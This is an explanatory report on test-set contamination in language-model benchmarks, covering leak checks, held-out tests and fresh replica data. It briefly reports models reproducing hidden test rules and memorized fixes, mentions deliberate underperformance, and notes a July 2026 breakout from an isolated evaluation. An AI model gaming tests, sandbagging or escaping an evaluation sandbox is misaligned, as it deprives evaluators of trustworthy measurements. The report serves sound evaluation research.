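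An outside evaluator of a closed model can read transcripts and ask the model to recite test items, but cannot search the training data. A recited item would prove a leak, but a failure to recite one rules out very little. Evaluators usually have only the developer's word even for the date the training data ends. Angulo and colleagues therefore think "unknown" is often the truthful answer for the first three routes, and they want evaluators to say whether nobody outside could know, nobody checked, or the developer declined to tell. "Unknown" is harder to justify for the other two routes, because an evaluator can alter the items and read the transcripts without the developer's help.

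### What recent checks have found

Qin and colleagues tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The table shows the share of test items that each model wrote out in full on six of those benchmarks. It also shows each model's average score on all 20, before and after the researchers marked every leaked item wrong. They call the adjusted average the Anti-Hack score.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
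|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
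| Anti-Hack score | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base goes from first place to last. The leak rates are strong evidence that its original scores are unreliable, but the Anti-Hack score is a poor estimate of its ability because every leaked item is counted as wrong, even if the model could have solved it without the leak. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score falls from 100% to 3.7%, the share of problems it did not recite. DeepSeek's model, with far fewer leaks, scores 76% on HumanEval.

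Dropping the leaked items from the test, instead of marking them wrong, gives a more plausible picture.

| Benchmark | ERNIE's original score | Leaked items marked wrong | Leaked items dropped | Other three models' original scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97 | 88 to 96 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86 | 72 to 85 |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | about 50 | 48 to 51 |

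On GPQA-Main, the leak seems to have added about 9 points to ERNIE's score, which would otherwise have been level with its rivals' scores. The adjusted scores are only rough estimates, because the leaked items may have been easier or harder than the rest, some of the remaining items may have leaked without being recited, and only 73 items are left on OpenBookQA. But ERNIE also had the highest score of the four models on MATH-500, where none of them recited a complete item, so its last place after the adjustment probably understates its ability. The adjustment is also slightly unfair to the cleaner models. About a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek's model loses comes from WinoGrande, whose matches are not evidence of a leak.

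The same choice arises with the 200-item test. Suppose 20 of its items had leaked and the model got them all right. Marking them wrong gives 100 out of 200, or 50%, and dropping them gives 100 out of 180, or 56%. Dropping them raises the odds favoring a true rate of 55% over 70% from 33 to 1 to about 4,100 to 1. Discovering a leak therefore makes a low score stronger evidence that the model is below a threshold.

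Leaks can also involve the hidden checks that decide whether an agent has completed a task. In a November 2026 report, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 sometimes stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests as though they were part of its instructions. When a task was edited to contradict such a rule, the model kept following the original rule. Qin and colleagues ran a similar test on Kimi K3.1 Pro and found apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. When they asked the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

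An AI judge did the counting, and a capable model might guess some of the rules. In a task that asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test required, but these ranges are a convention that a musician might also supply. Guessing is a much less plausible explanation when a model keeps following a rule that the task now contradicts.

The best-known example of a contaminated benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to fix each bug without seeing the tests used to check the fix. OpenAI built this version in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because some tests rejected correct fixes and models had seen some of the solutions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

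OpenAI audited only the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and reports that at least 59.4% of them were flawed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The true share may be higher because nobody audited the other 362 tasks, though flaws were most likely in the tasks that were audited.

Flawed tasks and contamination make each other worse. One flawed task required a parameter called "edit_only" that its description did not clearly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had introduced the parameter. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. When a test rejects most correct fixes, passing it is better evidence that the model has seen the solution than that it can program.

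OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check for this and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. It published examples but no overall rate, so it is unclear how much of any model's score came from leaks. The research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer leaks and no model reproduced a complete fix.

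### Leaks that models forget

Test items in the training data do not necessarily raise a model's score. Large models train on trillions of tokens, and later training can erase the effect of a few early copies of a test.

Bordt and colleagues planted test questions in training data to measure how much they raised a model's accuracy and whether the gain lasted. They counted training length in units of 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount recommended by a study of a model called Chinchilla. Many recent models train for more than ten units. In a model with 774 million parameters trained for one unit, four copies of each question raised accuracy on those questions by about 15 points. In a smaller model, they planted the questions during the second unit and then continued training on new text. After five more units, the gain had disappeared, even for questions planted 144 times.

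A larger model, OLMo-7B, gained an average of 17 points from training on four copies of several benchmarks, but lost 87% of that gain after 13% of its remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found similar forgetting in the newer OLMo-2, although the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five more units of training.

A few copies may also barely raise the score when the model has to write out a solution instead of choosing an option. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and reached the ceiling at about 100. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Yet even one copy led nearly all the models to assign a noticeably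 higher probability to the official solutions, so a check based on probabilities can detect a leak too small to affect the score. Fewer copies may be enough to raise a modern model's score, because the largest model tested had 344 million parameters and, among those tested, larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models released after the 2025 AIME mathematics exam scored higher on it than their results on an older benchmark, MATH-500, would predict. Across 90 results, they scored slightly higher, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. This is evidence against a large leak but does not rule out a modest one.

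Forgetting requires a lot of new training after the leak. The ZebraLogic puzzles were in data that Olmo 3 trained on near the end, when little training remained to overwrite them. Bordt and colleagues also found that models remember questions best when the copies are spread throughout training, which is likely for a popular benchmark that many websites have copied. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base can still recite most of HumanEval, so its training was not enough to make it forget the benchmark. A few early copies in a very long training run are probably harmless, but we can't assume that a model has forgotten late or frequent ones.

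### Discounting a score

To adjust for a possible leak, we need the probability that leaked answers would let an incapable model pass. If a capable model passes a test with probability 0.9 and an incapable one with probability 0.05, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.05, or 18, in favor of capability. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the model was capable should raise that to 67% after a pass.

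Now suppose that half of all incapable models have leaked answers that they can still use, and that these models pass as often as capable ones. An incapable model's chance of passing becomes

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475

and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.475, or 1.9. The same pass now moves a 10% prior only to 17%. In general, the ratio is

s / (c × q + (1 − c) × f)

where s is a capable model's chance of passing, f is an incapable model's chance without a leak, c is the share of incapable models with usable leaked answers, and q is the chance that such a model passes.

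Leaks weaken the evidence from a fail much less than the evidence from a pass. Without leaks, an incapable model is 9.5 times as likely to fail as a capable one (0.95/0.1). If half of incapable models have leaked answers, the ratio drops to about 5.3 (0.525/0.1) because incapable models fail less often.

| Incapable models with usable leaks | Ratio for capability after a pass | Probability of capability after a pass | Ratio against capability after a fail | Probability of capability after a fail |
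|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 67% | 9.5 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 9.7 | 52% | 9.1 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 6.7 | 43% | 8.7 | 1.3% |
| 25% | 3.4 | 28% | 7.4 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 17% | 5.3 | 2.1% |
| All | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 | 10% |

Even a 5% chance of a usable leak cuts the ratio for a pass nearly in half. Making the test harder does not help much. If an unaided incapable model passed only once in 1,000 attempts, a pass would have a ratio of 900 without leaks but about 20 if 5% of incapable models had a usable leak.

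Repeating the test on different items from the same benchmark does not help either. Without leaks, and if the two results are independent, two passes give a ratio of 18 × 18, or 324. If half of incapable models have seen leaked answers to the whole benchmark, a second pass raises the ratio only from 1.89 to 1.99, and no number of further passes can raise it above 2.

These figures rest on several assumptions. One is that capable models pass 90% of the time whether or not they have seen the answers. This matters little, because if half of the capable models had seen the answers and that raised their pass rate to 100%, the ratio for a pass would be 2.0. The ratio for a fail depends more on the assumption that capable models fail only 10% of the time. A capable model may also fail because the testers set it up badly or because it deliberately underperforms, which would make a fail weaker evidence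 than the table suggests.

The share of incapable models with usable leaks is the hardest number to justify, and checks for leaks can help estimate it. Suppose we start with a share of one half for both capable and incapable models, and a check that would catch 80% of usable leaks, without false alarms, finds nothing. The share falls to about 17%, and the likelihood ratio for a pass rises from 1.9 to 4.7, so a pass now raises the probability that the model is capable from the 10% prior to 34%. If the check would catch only 20% of leaks, finding nothing raises the ratio to just 2.1.

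## Keeping a test set held out

Most checks for leaks happen after training, and outsiders can rarely run the most informative ones. A held-out test is meant to prevent leaks by keeping its items from developers and out of training data. This can make a pass much stronger evidence that a model is capable. In the earlier example, cutting the share of incapable models with usable leaked answers from half to 5% makes the likelihood ratio for a pass about five times as large.

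### Splitting the items

Suppose a test-writer has 400 items. Developers need some of them to learn the format and fix problems in their setup, so the writer publishes 200, chosen at random, and hides the rest. Because the split is random, a model that has seen neither half should score about the same on both, and a much higher score on the public half suggests overfitting or contamination. Only a large gap is good evidence of either, though. If the model's true accuracy is 60%, each score has a standard error of 3.5 points and the gap has a standard error of 4.9, so chance alone could produce a gap of 9 points.

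Comparing scores on the public and hidden parts of a benchmark is harder when the parts differ in difficulty. ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks made of abstract puzzles. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, accepts a new score from an outside submission only if the public and hidden scores roughly agree. The two scores can differ by up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier than the hidden ones, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are closely matched, and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3, where the public tasks are harder.

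The 3-point limit is strict for a small test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, states that the hidden set used for this purpose has 120 tasks. If those tasks were drawn at random, a system with a true success rate of 50% would score within 3 points of that rate only about half the time, so the rule could reject many honest submissions.

ARC Prize also monitors whether the gap narrows over time and treats narrowing as a possible sign that the hidden tasks have leaked. But the gap must also narrow when both scores approach 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, where the hidden tasks are easier, a leak would widen the gap.

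Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level academic questions, 2,500 of which are public. Scale Labs describes a further private set, used only to check periodically for overfitting to the public questions. Readers need a model's scores on both sets before the private set gives them any more reason to trust the public score.

### Limiting uses and feedback

Scores alone can reveal the answers to a hidden test. Suppose a participant submits answers to 200 true-or-false items, changes one answer and submits again. If the number of right answers goes up by one, the new answer is correct. Repeating this for each item would reveal the entire answer key in about 200 submissions. The keeper of a hidden test should therefore decide in advance how many uses to allow and how much each one reveals.

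*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) recommends telling the developer only whether each attempt passed. The developer can use the practice items freely but learns nothing else about the hidden ones. The number of attempts can then grow exponentially with the number of hidden items, provided that the developer stops after a few attempts have passed. With the reusable holdout, the limit on overfitted attempts grows only with the square of the number of hidden items.

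This follows from the counting argument behind the Ladder. Until a variant passes, every reply is "fail", so the developer could have listed all the variants in advance. The calculation for models fixed in advance therefore applies.

Suppose the keeper passes any variant that gets at least 140 of the 200 hidden items right. A variant with a true rate of 60% has about a 0.2% chance of doing so by luck. If the developer has 20 attempts and stops at the first pass, the chance of passing such a variant is under 5%. But if the developer can continue until a second pass, the number of variants that could come up rises from 20 to 210, and the upper limit on that chance rises to about 46%. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another small holdout to measure how strong a passing result is.

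ARC Prize's contests also limit feedback. In 2025 the leaderboard showed scores on 120 "semi-private" tasks during the contest, and the organizers reported scores on another 120 fully private tasks only once, after it closed. For commercial models, ARC Prize uses a single run and warns companies not to treat its evaluations as a development tool. But the warning does not cap the number of evaluations, and a company that releases models often will still collect many scores.

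The keeper should also log every use, including the versions of the data, code, prompts and judging model. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires these versions to be fixed for each private evaluation and allows only overall scores to leave the private set. The log should also include abandoned runs and unpublished results, so that readers can correct for selection.

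A test also needs a rule for when to retire it. The keeper could retire it when the allowed uses run out, when items appear online, or when the scores no longer separate the best models. ARC Prize releases a new version of its test roughly every year, and according to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, 2026 is the last year for ARC-AGI-2 in the official contest.

### Choosing who holds the items

The developer, an outside evaluator or a government institute could hold the hidden part. The table gives general tendencies, all of which have exceptions.

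| | Developer | Outside evaluator | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Benefits from good results and could train on the items | Has less at stake, but may depend on developers for money or computing credits | Has no product to sell, but may face political pressure |
| Access to the model | Full access, including to unreleased versions | Usually only through the developer's interface and on its terms | Depends on agreements or legal powers |
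| Chance to find faulty items | Has many outputs to inspect, but most reason to question items its own model fails | Can compare answers from several companies' models, but may have few staff | Can use experts with security clearance, but few others can check their work |

Two organizations can also share custody of a test set. Epoch AI made FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it first commissioned. Epoch can test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch planned to give OpenAI the statements of 50 problems but withhold their solutions. In a discussion of the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch staff described a verbal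 agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the later terms of OpenAI's access to the benchmark. OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in the harder Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch has since corrected the benchmark and removed some problems, but OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it. The table compares two OpenAI models' scores on that part and on the rest, including GPT-5.2 Pro's results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

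| Model and tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out by Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

The 10-point gap in the first row is what a leak would look like, but with only 53 problems held out, its 95% interval runs from about −4 to 25 points. Neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI did not have, which is the opposite of what a leak would produce. However, these two results are not independent, because both models attempted the same problems and the 20 held-out ones may be easier. Other companies have neither set of problems, so if their models also do much better on the 20 held-out ones, the gap is probably due to difficulty.

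### Sending hidden items to a developer

Even when an outside party holds the test set, it usually has to send the items to the developer's computers to test a model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes that these prompts reach the developer as plain text and that contracts against storing them rely on trust. The evaluator could instead run the model on its own machines, but the paper reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a leading closed model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

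ARC Prize calls one of its hidden sets "semi-private" for this reason. It requires companies to agree not to retain any data, but acknowledges that some tasks could leak over time. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that in June 2026 ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic was keeping all prompts to the model for 30 days. Epoch published FrontierMath scores for Fable 5 the same month, though it may have had a different arrangement with Anthropic.

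Evaluators have more choice over where to run models with public weights. For data security, Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through another hosting company, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The service failed so often that Epoch used a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 instead of all 290, which made the score less precise.

*Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine AI providers had terms of service that could limit benchmarking. Only Cohere's mentioned benchmarking explicitly. The other five banned using the service to build competing products, and it is unclear how far such a ban would apply to independent evaluators.

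Technical safeguards could reduce the need for trust, but many proposals protect only the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes one that requires the developer to read and approve all the evaluator's code. More generally, the paper argues that proposals for cryptographic proofs of a test result often assume the developer can see the whole test. A scheme that protected both sides would let the evaluator test a closed model on hidden items without either party seeing the other's secrets.

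### What hiding the items leaves open

Keeping a test set hidden blocks only one of the five contamination routes that Angulo and colleagues describe. One of the remaining routes is exposure to a question's source material, which is widespread in expert fields such as law and genomics because the facts behind a question are usually public before anyone writes the question.

Training on similar items can also raise a model's score on a test set that hasn't leaked. Claude Opus 5 improved greatly over Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but much less on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional Witness puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though the test can't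 show what Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. Two puzzles are too few to settle the question, but keeping a test set secret doesn't prevent training on similar games.

Letting models search the web during a test creates a separate risk. Epoch has allowed web search on FrontierMath because the problems are not public and looking up mathematics papers is a legitimate way to solve them (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). The transcripts still need checking, because a model could find an answer that someone has posted online. ARC Prize turns web search off because a model's searches could leak hidden tasks onto the web. Even turning off the network is not a complete safeguard, as the July 2026 breakout from an isolated evaluation showed.

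### Whether hidden tests last longer

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are near its ceiling and no longer show which model is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones, even though keeping test data private could slow saturation by limiting leaks.

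They measured how tightly the top five scores cluster, using the index

S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high. Larger tests tended to have lower values. The share with high values was 43% among benchmarks under two years old and 55% among those over five, but the relationship with age was not statistically significant on its own.

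The study's comparison of public and private benchmarks is weak evidence that hiding a test has no effect, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If hiding a benchmark halved its chance of saturation, from 48% to 24%, a group of four private benchmarks would still include at least two saturated ones about a quarter of the time.

The index can also be high when scores are far from the ceiling. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items in the standard error, so a 200-item test would count as having about 14 items. If the best model scored 66% on that test and the fifth-best scored 60%, the index would be about 0.9. They call this kind of clustering "stagnation" and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

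Saturation can also mean that models have mastered the task. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on the ARC-AGI-2 equivalent, but only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Models can still get better at a hidden test, and a high score on one that has not leaked is good evidence that they have. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, hidden subsets that change over time, and rules, set when a benchmark is designed, for when to retire it.

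### Letting outsiders check a secret test

The main objection to secret tests is that outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good. FrontierMath shows that this is a serious problem. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, but in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). After these changes, scores rose across the board, but rankings stayed similar.

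These errors make a model look less capable than it is. If ten of the 80 answers marked wrong on the 200-item test were actually right, the number of correct answers would rise from 120 to 130, and the evidence would favor a true rate of 70% instead of 55%.

Publishing a few sample items lets outsiders judge their quality, but a keeper could choose the best ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) proposes a way to prevent this:

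1. The keeper publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the set of items without revealing them.
2. Independently run servers record when the commitment arrived.
3. A public source of random numbers, which nobody can predict in advance, determines which items the keeper must reveal.
4. Anyone can check that the revealed items are the ones selected and that they match the commitment.

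The unrevealed items never reach the servers. A random sample of ten of the 200 items would almost certainly include a faulty one if 42% were faulty, and would include one about two-thirds of the time if 10% were. Revealing ten items would barely affect the precision of later scores. But reviewers also have to recognize the faults, which can be hard. One of FrontierMath's few public problems contained an error that Epoch did not fix until January 2026, about 11 months after the date in the public set's name.

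A third party can also vouch for the test. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its methods, data security and publication rules, though not every result. It also discloses its donors and bars staff with an interest in a company from decisions about testing that company's models. These measures make favoritism less likely, but reviewers would have to work through the hidden items to find faulty ones. For FrontierMath, Epoch would need OpenAI's permission under their agreement to show outside reviewers the problems OpenAI commissioned.

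The keeper can also publish the whole test after retiring it. Anyone could then look for faulty items and recalculate old scores, and a commitment published at the start would show that the keeper had not replaced any items. But people may already have acted on the scores by then. Some tests can never be published because the questions or answers would help someone build a weapon. For those, the only outside check is a review by people cleared to see them.

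## Collecting new test data and comparing it with the old

Suppose an evaluator writes 200 new items to the same brief as the first 200, and the model again gets 120 right. The model can't have seen these items, no developer has used their scores to choose anything, and any luck in the first draw of items does not carry over to the second. The evaluator can therefore multiply the odds favoring a true rate of 55% over 70% by 33 a second time, which brings them to about 1,090 to 1. Unlimited reruns of the old items could not have raised them above about 190 to 1. The standard error on all 400 items is √(0.24/400), or about 2.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 65%.

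The new items are such strong evidence because they could easily have contradicted the old ones. If the true rate were 70%, the model would probably have answered about 140 of the new items correctly, which would have shifted the combined odds to about 380 to 1 in favor of 70%.

A lower score on the new data could be due to chance, harder items, or an old score inflated by overfitting or leaked test data. Only inflation is a reason to distrust the old score, so the evaluator has to design the comparison to separate it from the other two causes.

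### Designing the comparison

A sound comparison has five steps:

1. Follow the original recipe, with the same kinds of sources, instructions to writers, answer format and quality checks.
2. Match the difficulty of the two sets, using human solvers or models that cannot have seen the old items.
3. Write down the analysis before scoring anything, including which models to test, which items to exclude and how large a gap would matter.
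4. Run the old and new items under one setup, with the same prompt, tools and limits.
5. Calculate each model's gap (old score minus new score) and subtract the gap of the clean models.

For step 2, *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests rating each item by the share of a panel of clean models that answer it correctly. The panel has to be large, because noisy difficulty estimates can make matched sets unequal, as the critique of the ImageNet replication showed. Step 4 rules out taking the old score from the developer's announcement and measuring only the new one. The developer may have used a prompt that suited the model, and the gap between the scores would then include the effect of the prompt.

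*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared scores on original and paraphrased items from four benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the right ending for a short passage, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. Models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test dropped by as much, because rewording the endings made the items harder for every model. Someone who looked only at the raw gap would therefore have wrongly concluded that the clean models were contaminated too.

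*CoEval* (2026) trained a small model to memorize 200 public science questions. The model then scored 100% on those questions and 74% on 100 new ones, a gap of 26 points. Its gap before this training was 10 points, and subtracting that leaves about 16 points due to memorization. Because there were so few new questions, the 95% interval for that figure is wide, from roughly 1 to 31 points.

Clean models can be hard to find. In one set of 12 models, Xiao and Cheng found no clean model for 9 of 11 benchmarks, because nearly every model was newer than the benchmark. In a larger set, the clean models were few, old and weak, and a weak model's gap doesn't reliably predict a strong one's. *ConStat* (2024) deals with this by fitting a curve through the results of many reference models, which predicts a model's score on one set from its score on the other. The reference models are a sample, so the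 method has to resample them to get reliable error rates. With only a handful of reference models, the curve can overfit.

### How many items a comparison needs

For two separate sets of n items each and a model scoring near 60%, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.24/n). To have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to be 2.8 standard errors wide. (The significance test requires 1.96 and the 80% adds 0.84.) The number of items needed in each set is therefore

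n = 2 × 0.24 × (2.8 / gap)²

| Gap to detect (points) | Items per set, one model alone | Items per set, compared with one clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 380 | 280 |
| 15 | 170 | 125 |
| 20 | 95 | 70 |

The last column assumes that the clean and suspect models' answers are as strongly correlated as those of the old model and its successor were in the earlier paired comparison. Under that assumption, subtracting the clean model's gap reduces the number of test items needed, as well as removing a bias.

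With 200 old and 200 new items, an evaluator can reliably detect only score gaps of about 14 points or more. Even unlimited new items would lower that threshold only to about 10 points, because the score on the old 200 has its own standard error of 3.5 points.

Small new tests are still worth running. The evaluation set of *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles that people posted online, includes 56 puzzles that appeared on or after May 1, 2026. At 60% accuracy, the standard error on this subset is about 6.5 percentage points. *Puzzling-Bench* calls the subset useful but not decisive, partly because a difference in scores between older and newer puzzles could come from exposure to the older ones or from a change in difficulty over time. Three of the nine models also have stated training cutoffs in June 2026, so they may have seen some of the 56 puzzles in training.

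Fifty new items can expose a badly inflated score. If a model scored 90% on the old 200 items and got only 30 of the 50 new ones right, the gap would be 30 points with a standard error of about 7. The new results are also evidence of the model's accuracy apart from the comparison. Getting 30 right would justify a modest update, multiplying the odds that its true accuracy is 55% rather than 70% by 2.4.

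### Rewriting a benchmark from scratch

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a replica of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K with new problems written by people without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one with a set number of solution steps. A second person then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the checks, and the team dropped another 170 so that answer sizes would match GSM8K's.

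The team then tested whether the new problems matched the old ones. People who tried to spot the one GSM1k problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, which suggests that the new ones were no harder. But they solved only about 60 problems per set, too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which had not been trained on GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets, but they are too weak at mathematics to reliably reveal a difference in difficulty.

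Scores fell by up to 8 points on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Near 60% accuracy, sets of this size can reliably detect only gaps of about 5.6 points or more, so a consistent drop across a family is better evidence than a small drop in one model.

Leaked problems probably explain part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but one of the most overfitted models assigned it a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with step-by-step feedback on solutions, which may have helped it solve GSM8K problems without having seen them. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or kept whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K.

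The gap measures how much a score is inflated, but it is weak evidence of whether the model has seen the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept the test out of only that model's data. They think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the answers. A model with a large gap can also still be capable. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

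### Using tasks that carry a date

Writing a replica is expensive, and a new one is needed once it leaks. Some benchmarks instead collect new tasks from material that people produce for other purposes. LiveBench draws on recent mathematics contests, papers, news articles and datasets. According to *Position* (2026), it replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so the whole set is replaced in about six months. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records each contest's date, so testers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff.

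An obvious weakness of this comparison is that contest problems may get harder over time. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) controls for this with models whose cutoffs are later than every problem in the set. These models could have seen all the problems, so if their scores drop at another model's cutoff, the cause must be something other than leakage, such as a change in the mix of problems. For one model, DeepSeek-V3-0324, the estimated inflation was 5.1 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The researchers also tested false cutoff dates. The signal was strongest at two of these, April and May 2024, rather than at the model's real cutoff of July 2024, so the researchers do not claim to have detected a leak. They could have reported one if they had been free to choose the cutoff date after seeing the results.

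Live-kBench, a renewable benchmark of Linux kernel crashes, provides a more suggestive result. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro did better on bugs that developers had fixed before its January 2025 cutoff than on later ones. The difference was 6.85% in resolving the crash and 22.73% in producing a patch nearly the same as the developers' own. Memorization would produce this pattern, because a model that has memorized a fix will reproduce it. Easier bugs could also raise the share of crashes resolved, but they would be less likely to make the patches match the developers'. The two groups of bugs came mostly from the same parts of the kernel but may still differ in difficulty.

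Zhang, Jin and colleagues also used a contest with a known date, AIME 2025. They compared it with MATH-500 and found no clear leak, but their method would miss one if other leaks had raised newer models' MATH-500 scores by a similar amount.

The dates of new test data also need checking. *BioStudyBench* (2026) builds tasks from biomedical papers that appeared after June 2026, the latest cutoff its developers found among the models they tested. They dated each paper by its first appearance anywhere, including as a preprint, which excluded 95 candidates whose journal dates were late enough to qualify. They decided against using older papers and telling the models to ignore what they knew, because models do not reliably follow that instruction.

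### Altering known tasks

A third way to get new items is to modify old ones. MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, takes 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and changes their requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. It also updates the reference solutions and tests to match, so a memorized solution no longer passes.

Qin and colleagues, in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, reran the comparison on their own computers.

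| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Altered tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop (points) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

The researchers used the same software for both sets, but ran each original task four times and each altered task twice. This does not bias the averages, but it makes the scores on the altered tasks less precise. If the sets were two unrelated groups of 89 tasks, each run once, the standard errors of the two models' drops would be about 6.9 and 6.3 points, and DeepSeek's drop would narrowly miss statistical significance. The actual standard errors are probably smaller, because the altered tasks derive from the originals and every task was run more than once. The difference between the two drops is too small to show that one model's score fell more than the other's.

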